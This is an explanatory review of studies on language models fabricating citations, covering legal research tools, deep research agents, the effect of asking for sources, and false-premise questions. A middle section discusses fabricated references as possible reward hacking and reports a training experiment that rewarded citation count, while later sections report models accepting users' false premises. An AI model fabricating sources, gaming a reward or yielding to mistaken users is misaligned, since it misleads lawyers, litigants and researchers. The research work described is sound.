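The researchers conclude in their blog post that hallucination rates in free or cheap models are probably not improving for legal work. That was a fair conclusion about models up to late 2025, but the test does not cover the models free users have had since then or the paid versions many lawyers use.

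### Commercial tools that search before they answer

Magesh and colleagues (2025) found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of the answers from commercial legal research tools, and this is the figure usually cited for such products. Naboulsi considers it the most troubling of the published rates because the tools query a case-law database before they answer. That search should make them much more reliable, and vendors have sold them on that basis.

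Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if it got the law wrong or cited a source that did not support what it said. Many of the failures were thus misrepresented sources or legal errors, although the figure is often misread as a rate of invented cases. They also scored whole answers rather than individual citations, so their range cannot be ranked against the 6.57% for GPT-5.1. The products date from 2024, so the result is more a historical record than a guide to what the same vendors sell now.

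In a more recent study, *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested web links rather than full references. Some of the links came from models that could search the web while answering. Others came from "deep research" agents, which run many searches in sequence and then write a long report with citations.

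The researchers visited each link automatically. If a link was dead, they looked for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, a large public archive of old web pages. A saved copy meant the link had once led to a real page. They classified dead links with no saved copy as hallucinated. The table gives results for five of the ten systems on a set of 100 research questions in finance, science and technology.

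| System | Links checked | Hallucinated | Dead, but once real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, deep research | 11,309 | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 0.0% |

The two deep research agents together had a hallucination rate of 10.7%, against 4.8% for the eight ordinary search models. The agents' combined rate mostly reflects Google's agent, which supplied nearly three quarters of their links. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than the average search model's, so these results don't show that deep research agents in general are less reliable.

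Longer reports widen the gap in how many hallucinated links a reader encounters. Google's agent gave about 113 links per report, of which about 15 were hallucinated. OpenAI's gave about 41, of which one or two were hallucinated. Gemini 2.5 Pro with ordinary search gave about 16 links per answer, of which fewer than one on average was hallucinated.

The archive is incomplete, so some of the "hallucinated" links may have led to real pages that it never saved. But a working link can lead to a page that has nothing to do with the claim and still pass this test. A bad link is also less serious than a fabricated citation if the rest of the reference is right, because the reader can still find the paper by its title.

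The share of dead links also varied with the subject of the question. A second set contained 168,021 links from answers to experts' questions in 32 fields, and the share of dead links of both kinds ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in health care and medicine. Models that gave more links did not have a lower share of dead ones. GPT-5.1 gave an average of 46.4 links per question, of which about four were dead, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 10.7, with about one dead link for every two questions.

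### Why a tool that searches can still get a citation wrong

A search tool gives the model documents to work from, but usually nothing forces the model to copy them.

A legal database may return a case on a neighbouring issue or the wrong version of the right law, so that the model never gets the right document. Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) studied the second problem in *NitiBench+*, using 1,670 questions taken from decisions of three Thai courts. In one case, a woman had died without a husband, children, parents or a named beneficiary, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the Social Security Fund. The Supreme Court decided in 2014 that the sister had no right to it. The relevant section of the law did not mention siblings until it was amended in 2015. A model given the current text answered that the sister could inherit, but the same model answered correctly when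 given the text in force in 2014.

Both answers cite the same section number, so checking the citation would reveal no error. The researchers gave 13 models the correct section in either its old or its current wording. On the ten-point scale that Thai bar examiners use, the models scored an average of 0.25 points lower with the current wording of amended sections, and 0.79 points lower where the section had since been repealed and there was no current text. The problem is sizable in Thailand, where 67% of the Supreme Court decisions that the researchers examined cite law that has since changed.

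On the benchmark's public leaderboard, 27 of 33 models scored higher with a search tool than without one, and six scored lower. The highest score was 7.78 out of 10. Without search, only five of the models with public weights could recall any Thai law.

The leaderboard also counts hallucinated citations, but a low count is weaker evidence of accuracy for statutes than for cases. An Act numbers its sections in order, so a model that guesses "section 77" will often cite a real but irrelevant section. When a model guesses the volume and page number of a court decision, they seldom match the case name it gave.

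Models also make errors in copying, which may explain some of the faulty references that Rao and Callison-Burch got from models with web search. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch suspect that something similar happens with links in long reports. An agent that has read dozens of pages may blend the patterns of their addresses into one that looks right but leads nowhere. They suggest that OpenAI's agent may avoid this by citing only pages it has opened, although they could not inspect its software.

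The model can also ignore the search and answer from memory. The column for links that were "dead, but once real" gives indirect evidence of this. Search engines keep some pages in their index after they go offline, so a model that takes its links from search results should give a few dead links that the archive has saved. Both Claude models in the test did. Four OpenAI search models, including the GPT-4o search preview, gave roughly 110 dead links in total, and the archive had no copy of any of them. We would expect this if the models had made up the addresses, though the samples were small.

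*Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) studies this kind of failure more directly, in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and other models. The researchers collected 225 facts that changed after the models' training data ended, in areas such as drug labels, finance and sport. A model that relies on its memory will tend to give the old value even when the search has returned the new one. But Luna still got 24 of 103 open questions right without any search, through memory or guesswork, which complicates the measurement. A correct answer with a correct-looking citation therefore doesn't prove that the model used the source it cites.

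### Are hallucinated references "a thing of the past"?

On 28 November 2026, Retraction Watch, a site that reports on withdrawn and faulty research, published its weekly list of links, *Weekend reads* (2026), under a headline that began "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past". The headline was most likely based on a new Stanford University study that was in the news at the time.

In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the experiments behind 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models from eight developers, released from July 2024 to September 2026. One of the findings was Walters and Wilder's 55% fabrication rate. Given the original prompts, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely fabricated a citation. In a blog post on the study, also titled *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, Turner (2026) describes the fabrication rate of the best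 current models as at or close to zero.

This is a real change, and it comes from the same task that produced the field's most quoted number. Queen and Zou call the finding "expired", but their definition allows some of the effect to remain. They fitted a trend to the results by model release date and called a finding expired if the effect had dropped to a fifth of its original size or less. A fifth of 55% is 11%, so a finding of this kind could expire while models on the trend line still invented about one reference in nine. Queen and Zou also note that an effect can expire overall but remain strong in individual models, and that some models still fabricate citations.

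Two related findings had weakened but not disappeared. Models still sometimes make up the names of software packages, and they still hallucinate more in niche subjects. Both cases are more like a lawyer's search for authority on a narrow point than a short literature review is.

This result seems to conflict with the 35.3% that Topaz and colleagues found for models released in the same year, partly because they tested different models. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 came out after their tests ended in July 2026. The task probably matters at least as much. A model writing a literature review can stick to well-known papers, which it can cite most reliably, and leave out less certain references. A model filling a gap in someone else's paragraph can only find the paper, guess or refuse. The literature-review test also looks only for fabricated citations, so it would not penalize a real paper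 listed with invented co-authors, which was the typical error of the stronger models in the biomedical study.

The good news therefore applies best to people who use one of the newest large models and let it choose the sources. There is less evidence for someone who needs a case on an unusual point of state law, and Queen and Zou's case study did not test court documents. Liu and colleagues did, but the last model they tested was GPT-5.1, which was about a year old by the time of the headline. Rerunning their 92 prompts on the current free version of ChatGPT would give better evidence about self-represented litigants than anything now available.

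Free services will probably give weaker results if they run on smaller models. Small models recalled the fewest references in the biomedical test, and they may also make poor use of checking tools. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch gave models a program that tests whether a link works and let them correct their own answers. With GPT-5.1, 0.6% of the links in the final answers were dead, compared with 7.5% in a preliminary trial with the much smaller GPT-5 nano. The small model ran the check, received the warning and then gave the same bad links again, sometimes for as many as 14 rounds of correction.

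Even a very low fabrication rate would leave some false references in circulation, because people now produce so many references with the help of AI. If one reference in 200 were fabricated, and the errors were independent, about 18% of papers with 40 references would contain at least one fabricated reference. False references from older models will also remain. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) conservatively estimates that papers from 2025 alone contain 146,932 hallucinated citations.

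## What changes when the user asks for sources

Most of the fabrication rates above come from tests that demanded references. Those tests didn't put the same questions to the same models without the demand, so they can't show how much it contributes. Naboulsi made that comparison in a pre-registered experiment, with the hypotheses and statistical tests on public record before any model received a question.

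### The same question with and without a request for citations

The experiment used 900 questions, split evenly between US federal case law, academic papers and medicine. In each field, 100 questions concerned well-known works, such as Supreme Court decisions with at least 100 later citations. Another 100 concerned real but obscure works with 2 to 49 citations. The last 100 were unanswerable because they concerned works that do not exist. Naboulsi searched four indexes for each invented title and discarded any that closely resembled a real one.

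Twelve models with public weights answered every question. They came from three model families, each at four stages of training, and Naboulsi calls each version a checkpoint. The stages are the base model, the model after training on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), the model after training on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better (preference training), and the finished release. Two families are based on Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, and the third is OLMo 2, with 13 billion.

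Each checkpoint received four versions of each question, with different endings. One version was the question alone, and another also asked for at least two academic citations. An answer counted as fabricated if at least one of its citations was false, and an answer with no citations counted as clean. The table gives the estimated share of fabricated answers.

| Checkpoints | Question alone | Citations requested | Change in points |
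|---|---|---|---|
| Nine post-trained | 34.18% | 73.70% | +39.52 |
| Three base | 9.04% | 0.77% | −8.27 |
| Difference between the two changes | | | 47.79 |

The bottom figure is an interaction, or difference of differences: 39.52 − (−8.27) = 47.79. It measures how much more the request raised fabrication in post-trained models than in base ones. The interaction was similar in all three fields, at 42.5 points for law and about 49 for the other two.

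The 39.5-point rise is the more useful number for someone using a chatbot. The interaction is eight points larger because it also includes the fall in the three base models, which mostly stopped citing when the prompt asked for citations. That fall is not a sign of caution, because base models continue text rather than carry out instructions. Across all four prompts, the OLMo 2 base model cited something in only 5.3% of its answers.

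Naboulsi later added three checkpoints: another post-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B, and the base and post-trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. When the user asked for citations, the post-trained models' fabrication rate rose by about as much as before, from 35.16% to 74.91% (39.75 points). But the base models' rate now fell by only 1.79 points, so the interaction shrank to 41.5 points. This was because the Qwen base model behaved much like a post-trained model, fabricating in 71.7% of its answers when asked for citations, up from 47.8%. Naboulsi does not know why. One guess is that the model's training text included many examples of instructions and answers.

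These rates are less certain than their decimal places suggest. A language model with web search classified most of the citations, and only Naboulsi checked its work. In a sample of 150 citations, the model identified 78% of those Naboulsi had labelled fabricated, and Naboulsi agreed with 78% of the model's "fabricated" verdicts. Because nobody else labelled the sample, it is unknown how often another expert would have disagreed with Naboulsi's labels. The model also became more likely to call a citation fabricated partway through the work, although most of Naboulsi's tests found no sign that this favoured one prompt over another.

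The registered plan counted any citation that matched a database record as real, but when Naboulsi checked 20 of those matches by hand, eight were fabricated. The figures above come from a second round of judging that corrected for this. Without that round, the interaction is 33.5 points on twelve checkpoints and 28.9 on fifteen, so the correction changes the size of the effect but not its direction.

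### Do models cite when nobody asks?

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, the audit of ten commercial models mentioned earlier, seems to show that models don't give citations unless asked. Its software found no formal citations in 3,030 answers to prompts that did not request references. The paper concludes that requests cause fabrication and that models have no built-in tendency to fabricate.

The control prompts do not support that conclusion. They included two instructions not to give citations, the first of which ruled out "specific papers, authors, or references", so a score of zero shows that the models followed instructions. Naboulsi's bare question had no such ban, and 67.7% of the answers to it contained a citation. That figure may be high for ordinary use, since many of the questions concerned particular works, but it shows that models sometimes give references when the prompt neither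 requests nor forbids them.

Asking for citations increased the average number per answer from 0.87 to 1.48, but it did not increase the share of answers that had any, which was 66.6% across the twelve checkpoints. An answer counts as fabricated if it contains even one false citation, so each extra citation adds to the risk.

Part of the effect therefore comes from the number of citations. When Naboulsi held that number constant in the fifteen-checkpoint data, the odds ratio for the interaction between the request and post-training fell from 6.75 to 2.28. A ratio of 1 would mean that the request affected base and post-trained models equally. But the adjustment cannot fully separate the effect of the request from that of the number of citations, because the request itself changes that number.

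### Longer answers and permission to abstain

A request for sources might also raise the fabrication rate simply by producing a longer answer with more room for references. The third ending tested this by asking for at least three substantial paragraphs without mentioning sources. In the nine post-trained checkpoints, the fabrication rate was 34.3% for the question alone, 45.5% for the longer answer and 73.8% with the request for citations. Length therefore has some effect, but the rate was 28.4 points higher with the request for citations than with the longer answer, or 12.6 points higher without the correction.

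Naboulsi had reason to expect the opposite, because in a pilot with one commercial model, asking for a longer answer had raised fabrication more than asking for citations. Before collecting the main data, Naboulsi committed to counting the hypothesis as failed if that result recurred. It did not recur in the open models, but the pilot is a reason not to assume that every commercial chatbot behaves as they did.

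The fourth ending asked for no citations. It told the model to say so plainly if it was not certain a source existed, because "uncertainty is preferred over a wrong citation". This table gives the raw share of fabricated answers for each type of question, with base and post-trained checkpoints combined.

| Question about | Question alone | Citations requested | Longer answer | Uncertainty allowed |
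|---|---|---|---|---|
| A well-known work | 16.2% | 44.9% | 13.8% | 11.4% |
| An obscure work | 29.4% | 50.9% | 30.3% | 8.2% |
| A work that does not exist | 55.0% | 60.8% | 68.1% | 13.9% |

Asking for sources increased fabrication most for well-known works, where a good answer was available. The fabrication rate rose 29 points for these works but only six for nonexistent ones, where more than half the answers were already fabricated. A likely reason is that a model can answer a question about a famous case with one correct citation but may invent a second when asked for two.

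Giving the models permission to be uncertain reduced fabrication for every type of question, and by three quarters for nonexistent works. (Elsewhere, Naboulsi calls the abstention rate "near zero", which is hard to reconcile with these figures.) The models also gave about half as many citations, 0.46 per answer instead of 0.87, so they may have withheld some real references too. The benefit varied widely between checkpoints.

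The experiment never combined this permission with a request for citations, so it does not show whether one sentence of caution can undo the effect of requesting them. The prompt in the ten-model audit did combine the two, telling models to cite only papers they were confident existed but also to list at least eight. Fabrication rates were still above 50%. Because the models and scoring differed from the experiment's, this is only weak evidence that a fixed quota can lead models to fabricate citations despite a warning.

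### Reward hacking or following instructions?

Naboulsi set out to test whether fabricated citations are a form of reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a measurable stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. Here the goal would be a well-sourced answer, and the stand-in would be an answer that looks well sourced. Raters who do not look up the references will score a false one as highly as a real one, so training could teach a model to give references even when they do not exist. This goes beyond the argument that tests reward guessing over not answering, because the false reference would earn extra credit.

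To see whether a careless rater would reward this behaviour, Naboulsi trained a simple program to choose between answers by the number of citations, their formatting and how plausible the author and journal names looked. The program chose the post-trained model's answer over the base model's in 86% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, that fell to 52%, barely better than chance. A rater of this kind therefore rewards the number of citations rather than how convincing their details are.

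The other possible explanation is that the model is following instructions, because post-training teaches models to do what users ask. If a user asks for two citations and the model can recall only one, it makes up the second. This can happen even if training never rewarded false references.

The main prediction of the reward-hacking account failed. Naboulsi expected post-training to raise fabrication most steeply for obscure works, which are real but unlikely to have been memorised by a model, because the incentive to invent should be strongest there. Fabrication on questions about those works rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in the final releases, but it rose about as steeply for well-known works. With twelve checkpoints, fewer than the 23 in the registered plan, the experiment had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. With fifteen, it had an 83% chance, and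 the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction to the prediction.

The timing also suggests that instruction-following explains most of the rise. Across all four prompts, OLMo 2's fabrication rate was 3.3% in the base model, 34.1% after supervised fine-tuning, 49.4% after preference training and 48.9% after the final stage. The two Llama families followed the same pattern. Supervised fine-tuning has no reward to hack, because the model only learns to imitate example answers. However, those examples could have come from models that had already learned to fabricate, and the further rise during preference training is what reward hacking would predict. *Truthful or Fabricated?* reports a similar effect in its experiments, where preference training can make models' explanations of their own reasoning less faithful.

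Naboulsi's verdict on reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven". The study compares finished checkpoints and never changes the reward. With or without reward hacking, post-trained models would be expected to fabricate more when asked for sources. A better test would train two copies of one model identically, except that one would be rewarded for including citations and the other only for citations that exist. If the first copy fabricated more in response to the same request, the reward would be the cause.

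In a small experiment reported in *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with a reward for citation count, legal-sounding vocabulary and length. The model largely stopped giving usable answers to yes/no legal questions, and 89.3% of its citations were implausible, many of them garbled names of landmark cases. The abstract gives no rate for the model before this training, so the figure alone does not show how much the reward increased the rate of implausible citations.

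In a Stanford student project, *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Goyal trained Llama 3.1 8B to cite references that exist. The model gained one point for each real reference and lost two for each false one, averaged over the references in the answer, with a small deduction for sentences that had no citation. On 40 medical questions, the share of false references fell from 85.5% to 76.7%. The result comes from a single training run, but it suggests that such a reward can reduce fabrication somewhat. It also suggests a limit, since the reward cannot supply references the model never learned.

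Goyal's rule gave an answer with no references a score of −1, while the model averaged −1.56 before training and −1.31 at its best. The model would have scored higher by citing nothing, but it kept giving more than seven references per answer, probably because it produced too few answers without references during training for the reward to reinforce them. On one niche question, the trained model shifted towards famous but off-topic papers. Rewarding a model only for citing papers that exist can therefore replace fabricated citations with misrepresented sources.

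All of these experiments used open models with at most 72 billion parameters. Naboulsi planned to test a set of commercial models but never did. Queen and Zou found that two of the newest commercial models rarely fabricate citations, even when asked for a literature review, so the 39.5-point rise should not be applied to those two.

### Recent work and unfamiliar topics

Users often want recent citations, and the ten-model audit found that asking for them makes fabrication more likely. The fabrication rate was 55.0% when the prompt asked for the most important and influential papers on a topic, and 74.1% when it asked for significant advances from 2020 to 2025. Every model fabricated more when asked for recent work, by 12 to 24 percentage points.

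Besides the difference in dates, one prompt asked for papers and the other asked for advances with a key paper for each. The audit also used a strict definition of fabrication. More than half of the references it rejected closely resembled a real paper, so many were probably corrupted versions of real references rather than invented ones. Both percentages are higher than the audit's overall rate of about 42%, presumably because that average includes an easier task in which models chose from a list of real papers.

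In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) asked four models without web search for five citations on each of 144 research questions, both with and without a restriction on publication years. The permitted ranges typically covered five years and all ended in 2025. With the restriction, the share of citations that the researchers could match to a real paper fell from 38.1% to 11.9% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, and from 23.5% to 1.9% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Not all the unmatched citations were fabricated, but 16 of the 35 doubtful ones that the researchers checked by hand were.

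At most 2.6% of any model's citations fell outside the requested date range, so a user who checked only the years would have seen little wrong. The dates are easy to get right because the user has just supplied the range. Recent papers may be harder to cite correctly because they have had less time to accumulate mentions in training text, and some may have appeared after the training data ended.

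Zhao and colleagues also asked for a survey of several approaches to each question, with eight citations instead of five. Claude Sonnet's share of verifiable citations rose to 47.5%, while that of the small Qwen 2.5 14B fell from 9.0% to 2.0%. Asking for more references does not always lower the share that can be verified, if the model can recall enough real papers and the request is broad enough to let it choose among them.

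The topic matters for the same reason. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write literature reviews on three mental disorders: major depression, which is widely known and heavily studied; binge eating disorder; and body dysmorphic disorder, which is less familiar. For each disorder, they requested a general overview and a specialised review of digital treatments. Every prompt asked for at least 20 citations. The researchers searched by hand for each citation GPT-4o gave and found that 35 of the 176 (19.9%) were fabricated.

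| Disorder | Fabricated in general review | Fabricated in specialised review |
|---|---|---|
| Major depression | 1 of 35 (3%) | 3 of 33 (9%) |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 (17%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 (32%) | 4 of 17 (24%) |

Familiarity made a clear difference. With both reviews combined, 6% of the citations on depression were fabricated, against 28% and 29% for the other two disorders. The real references on body dysmorphic disorder were also the least accurate, with 10 of 34 free of errors compared with 41 of 64 for depression. (The abstract gives 20 of 34, which does not match the detailed results.)

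The evidence on prompt specificity is much weaker. In the specialised reviews, 24.3% of citations were fabricated, compared with 16.7% in the general ones, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.21). The difference was significant only for binge eating disorder, and it was reversed for body dysmorphic disorder. Linardon and colleagues generated only one review per prompt, six in all, so a second attempt might have produced a different pattern.

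The minimum of 20 references may explain part of that pattern. More than 100 trials have tested digital treatments for depression, but only about a dozen have tested them for binge eating disorder and even fewer for body dysmorphic disorder. A review can cite other kinds of work, but for the last two disorders the prompt required more references than there were trials. GPT-4o gave 24 references for binge eating disorder, 11 of them fabricated. For body dysmorphic disorder, it gave only 17, four of them fabricated.

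## What changes when the user supplies half-remembered or mistaken details

People who ask a chatbot for a source often have a particular one in mind but remember only part of it. The details they type can help the model recall the right source, but the model can also invent a source that fits them.

### One query, four outcomes

Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot for a 1996 federal appeals case, somebody v. Tarrow, in which the court punished a company for deleting emails before anyone had sued it. This example is invented, but assume the case exists as *Ostrander v. Tarrow Freight*, decided in 1997. The lawyer then has the surname and the holding right but the year wrong.

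The best outcome is a correct find. The chatbot names *Ostrander*, gives its volume and page, and points out that the year was 1997.

The chatbot might instead offer a real but wrong case, such as a trademark dispute with a party named Tarrow or a famous decision on destroyed evidence that involves no Tarrow. A database lookup would confirm that the case exists. If the chatbot also says the case reached the holding the lawyer remembers, the answer misrepresents a real source.

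*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), the source of the 17% to 33% figure for commercial legal tools, describes an error by Lexis+ AI, which searches a database of real cases before it answers. The researchers asked it for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real but obscure case that a different judge had decided. The researchers suspect that the search matched the invented judge's name with that of the plaintiff, William Luther. A search for Tarrow could go wrong in the same way.

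The chatbot could also invent a case, such as *Whitcombe v. Tarrow Industries*, with a plausible volume and page number and the year 1996. The invented case would match the lawyer's memory better than *Ostrander* does, because the chatbot can give it whatever year the lawyer mentions. A close match with an uncertain memory is therefore weak evidence that a case is real.

Finally, the chatbot may abstain. A bare refusal avoids a false citation but doesn't help the lawyer find the case. In Taranukhin and Shwartz's account, a good answer can combine abstaining with asking for missing facts, warning the user, or correcting a false premise. Here the chatbot could reply that it cannot identify the case, ask which circuit decided it, and suggest search terms for a legal database.

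### Measuring what the details add

To measure the effect of the user's details, a researcher could send a model many queries like this one and compare the answers with those to neutral requests, which ask for a case on the same legal point without describing a particular case. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Outcome | Neutral request | Request with details | Change in points |
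|---|---|---|---|
| Correct find | 10% | 35% | +25 |
| Wrong real case | 30% | 25% | −5 |
| Invented case | 20% | 30% | +10 |
| Abstention | 40% | 10% | −30 |

The added fabrication is the rate of invented cases with the details minus the rate for the neutral request, or 30 − 20 = 10 percentage points. The rate of correct finds also rises, by 35 − 10 = 25 points. Both can rise because the details may lead the model to attempt an answer when it would otherwise have abstained. Someone who counted only one of these outcomes would miss either the benefit or the harm of the details.

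The neutral request must also ask for a citation. Otherwise the comparison would include the effect of asking for one, which raised fabrication by about 40 points in the post-trained models that Naboulsi tested. True and mistaken details need to be measured separately because they may have opposite effects. A neutral request has no single right answer, so any real case that supports the point must count as correct.

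### How true details can help

A detail from the user can help a model recall a case only if the model has stored that case. Calderon and colleagues found that models store many facts they fail to produce when asked, so there is often something to recall.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested how much a small hint helps. They had 16 open models answer general-knowledge questions from memory, then repeated the questions with the first token of the correct answer (a word or part of a word) already in place at the start of the response. The title refers to a similar effect in people, who can often produce a word they are struggling to recall once they hear its first sound.

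When the answer had at least two tokens, the hint corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. Larger models made fewer errors, but the hint corrected roughly the same share of them, 40% to 50% in all but the three weakest models. The hint worked best when the model already ranked the correct first token highly. It fixed about two thirds of the errors when that token was the model's second to fifth choice, but less than a third when it ranked below the top thousand.

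The models rarely found the right start without help. When the researchers had them try different first characters, accuracy improved little because the models still ranked their own wrong answers highest. A user who remembers a true detail may therefore supply something the model cannot find by trying again.

Hints made of random first tokens lowered accuracy in every model, and plausible but incorrect ones also lowered it in further checks on Llama 3.1. A lawyer who misremembers Tarrow as Farrow may therefore get a less accurate answer than one who gives no name.

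Applying this result to user-supplied details is an extrapolation, because those details appear in the question, while the hint appeared in the answer and the model had to continue from it. The hint also gives away part of the answer, so some of the corrected errors may be lucky guesses. Sok and colleagues found that the models could solve most of those questions on some attempts if they reasoned first, which suggests that the facts were usually stored in the models. But the test scored answers only as right or wrong, so it shows how a true detail might help a model find more correct references, not how many references a model would invent.

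### When a familiar name switches off "I don't know"

A true detail can also lead to a fabricated citation if the model recognises it but cannot recall the source. Anthropic researchers described a mechanism for this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal workings.

The researchers found a group of internal signals, active by default, that lead the model to decline a question. When the question contains a name that the model recognises, other signals suppress them and the model answers. For example, the model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked the same about Michael Batkin, an invented name. When the researchers artificially turned on the signals for a known answer, the model replied that Batkin plays chess.

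The mechanism fails when the model recognises a name but doesn't know the fact requested. The researchers asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", but that famous paper from his field is by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton. The researchers attribute the error to the model recognising Karpathy's name, which suppressed its default refusal even though it had no particular paper to recall.

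The model attached a real paper to the wrong author. The same failure could produce an invented title if no famous one was a close enough match. The finding also suggests that a prominent judge's name is a riskier detail than an obscure party's, because the model is more likely to recognise the judge and answer. The study did not test this on case law, and the finding comes from one model that is now old.

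### Filling in the missing parts

Some studies give a model part of a record and ask for the rest. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) gave four models the names of 5,000 real cases from each level of the federal courts and asked for the reporter citations. GPT-4 made errors on 62.1% of the Supreme Court cases, 72.7% of the appeals cases and 61.0% of the trial-court cases. Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2 made errors on more than 90% of cases at every level.

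These models usually got the citation number wrong even when the prompt gave the full case name, with both parties, which is more than many users remember. The result would be a corrupted citation to a real case. When the prompt also contained a few worked examples, GPT-4's error rate on trial-court cases fell to 27.0%. Some of that improvement may come from abstentions, which the scoring did not count as errors, although Dahl and colleagues describe them as generally rare.

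In another task, the models received a case's name and citation and had to identify who wrote the majority opinion. GPT-4 was wrong on 79.9% of the Supreme Court cases and 95.4% of the appeals cases. The models named some judges far too often. Llama 2 did this with Joseph Story, an influential nineteenth-century justice, and PaLM 2 with John McLean, who is better known for his dissents. A user who remembers a case's name and citation but not the judge may therefore get a prominent judge's name instead of the right one.

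A similar pattern appears outside law. Boudourides (2026), in *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4.1 mini rebuild structured records of philosophers, publications and thesaurus entries. The model gave the philosopher Kuno Fischer's birth date as 22 April 1824 instead of 23 July 1824. Only the year was right, so someone who remembered just the year would not have noticed the error. For publications, the model had to list the later works that cited them, and it missed up to 100% of those on record. This task is much harder than recovering a single reference, because many works may cite the same paper and few texts list them all.

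Asking a model whether a half-remembered case exists is also unreliable. When Dahl and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the names and citations of real cases, it confirmed more than 99% of them, but the researchers attribute much of this result to the models' tendency to answer yes about any case, including invented ones. Llama 2 wrongly denied the existence of 30.3% of the Supreme Court cases, and of all of them when the prompt included worked examples.

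### Questions with a false premise

Sometimes the mistaken detail is an event that never happened. In 2023, according to a news report that Dahl and colleagues cite, ChatGPT described a dissent by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the decision that established a right to same-sex marriage, although she had joined the majority.

Dahl and colleagues tested this kind of error in two ways. They asked models about a judge's dissent in a real case where that judge had written none, and they asked what year the Supreme Court had overruled a decision that it had never overruled. Each model received 1,000 questions of each type at each level of court. The table shows how often each model supplied the requested information instead of rejecting the premise or declining to answer.

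| Model | Nonexistent dissent, Supreme Court | Nonexistent dissent, appeals courts | Nonexistent overruling, Supreme Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69.1% | 84.2% | 53.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 33.8% | 40.8% | 82.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 99.0% | 98.3% | 100.0% |
| Llama 2 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 2.7% |

GPT-4 accepted invented dissents about twice as often as GPT-3.5 did but accepted fewer invented overrulings, so the stronger model was not consistently safer. Llama 2's near-perfect score is misleading. The model often replied that the case or the judge did not exist, although both were real, and Dahl and colleagues counted these replies as successful rejections. A model can therefore pass a false-premise test by doubting everything, which would make it useless for finding a real case.

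These percentages do not show how much fabrication the false premises added, because there is no neutral request to compare them with. The overrulings allow a partial comparison. On 279 Supreme Court decisions that later rulings really had overruled, GPT-4 still gave a wrong year 81.0% of the time. The false premise determined what the model invented, but most of its dates would have been wrong even if the premise had been true.

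Dahl and colleagues see a dilemma in this for developers, because a model that sticks to the user's question will repeat any mistake in it, while a model trained to challenge users' details may reject correct ones. They suggest that self-represented litigants need more correction than experienced lawyers because they are less likely to notice when a question rests on a mistake.

#### Better results with legal rules

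Magesh and colleagues found much less trouble with false premises. Their 202 questions included 22 with a mistaken view of the law, such as the idea that a pedestrian could be guilty of theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have reached someone's solar panels. The systems answered this type of question most accurately. The researchers found that agreement with the user contributed to 6% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI, 3% from Ask Practical Law AI and none from Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research.

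In one example, Lexis+ AI was asked for a decision showing that careless government action can violate the right to due process. It replied that careless interference cannot violate that right, though intentional interference can, and cited cases for both points.

The scoring was generous, because on these questions a refusal counted as correct if it mentioned that the search had found no relevant sources. Ask Practical Law AI declined to answer most of them. In an earlier trial that did not count towards the results, it accepted the false claim about Ginsburg's dissent and added further errors.

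Search does not fully explain the improvement. Magesh and colleagues also tested GPT-4 without search, under an instruction to avoid hedging, and it often corrected the user too. That seems to contradict the high rates in Dahl and colleagues, who also tested GPT-4. Magesh and colleagues used a version about five months newer, but the difference in questions probably matters more. A model can reject the theft of sunlight using general knowledge of law, but to reject an invented dissent in an obscure appeals case, it has to remember who wrote what in that case. Half-remembered citations are usually of this harder kind, so the good results on legal rules offer only limited reassurance.

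### Pressure from the user and from a source

Newer models resist a mistaken user better, at least on facts they have stored. Kumar and Chopra gave models the same wrong answers to 1,024 trivia questions, either in their misleading note from a "verified source" or from a user claiming to be a domain expert. The table shows how many percentage points each added to the models' share of wrong answers.

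| Model | Verified source | User claiming expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | +79.6 | +0.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +79.3 | +20.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | +78.1 | +15.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | +34.5 | −3.1 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | −0.1 | −1.4 |

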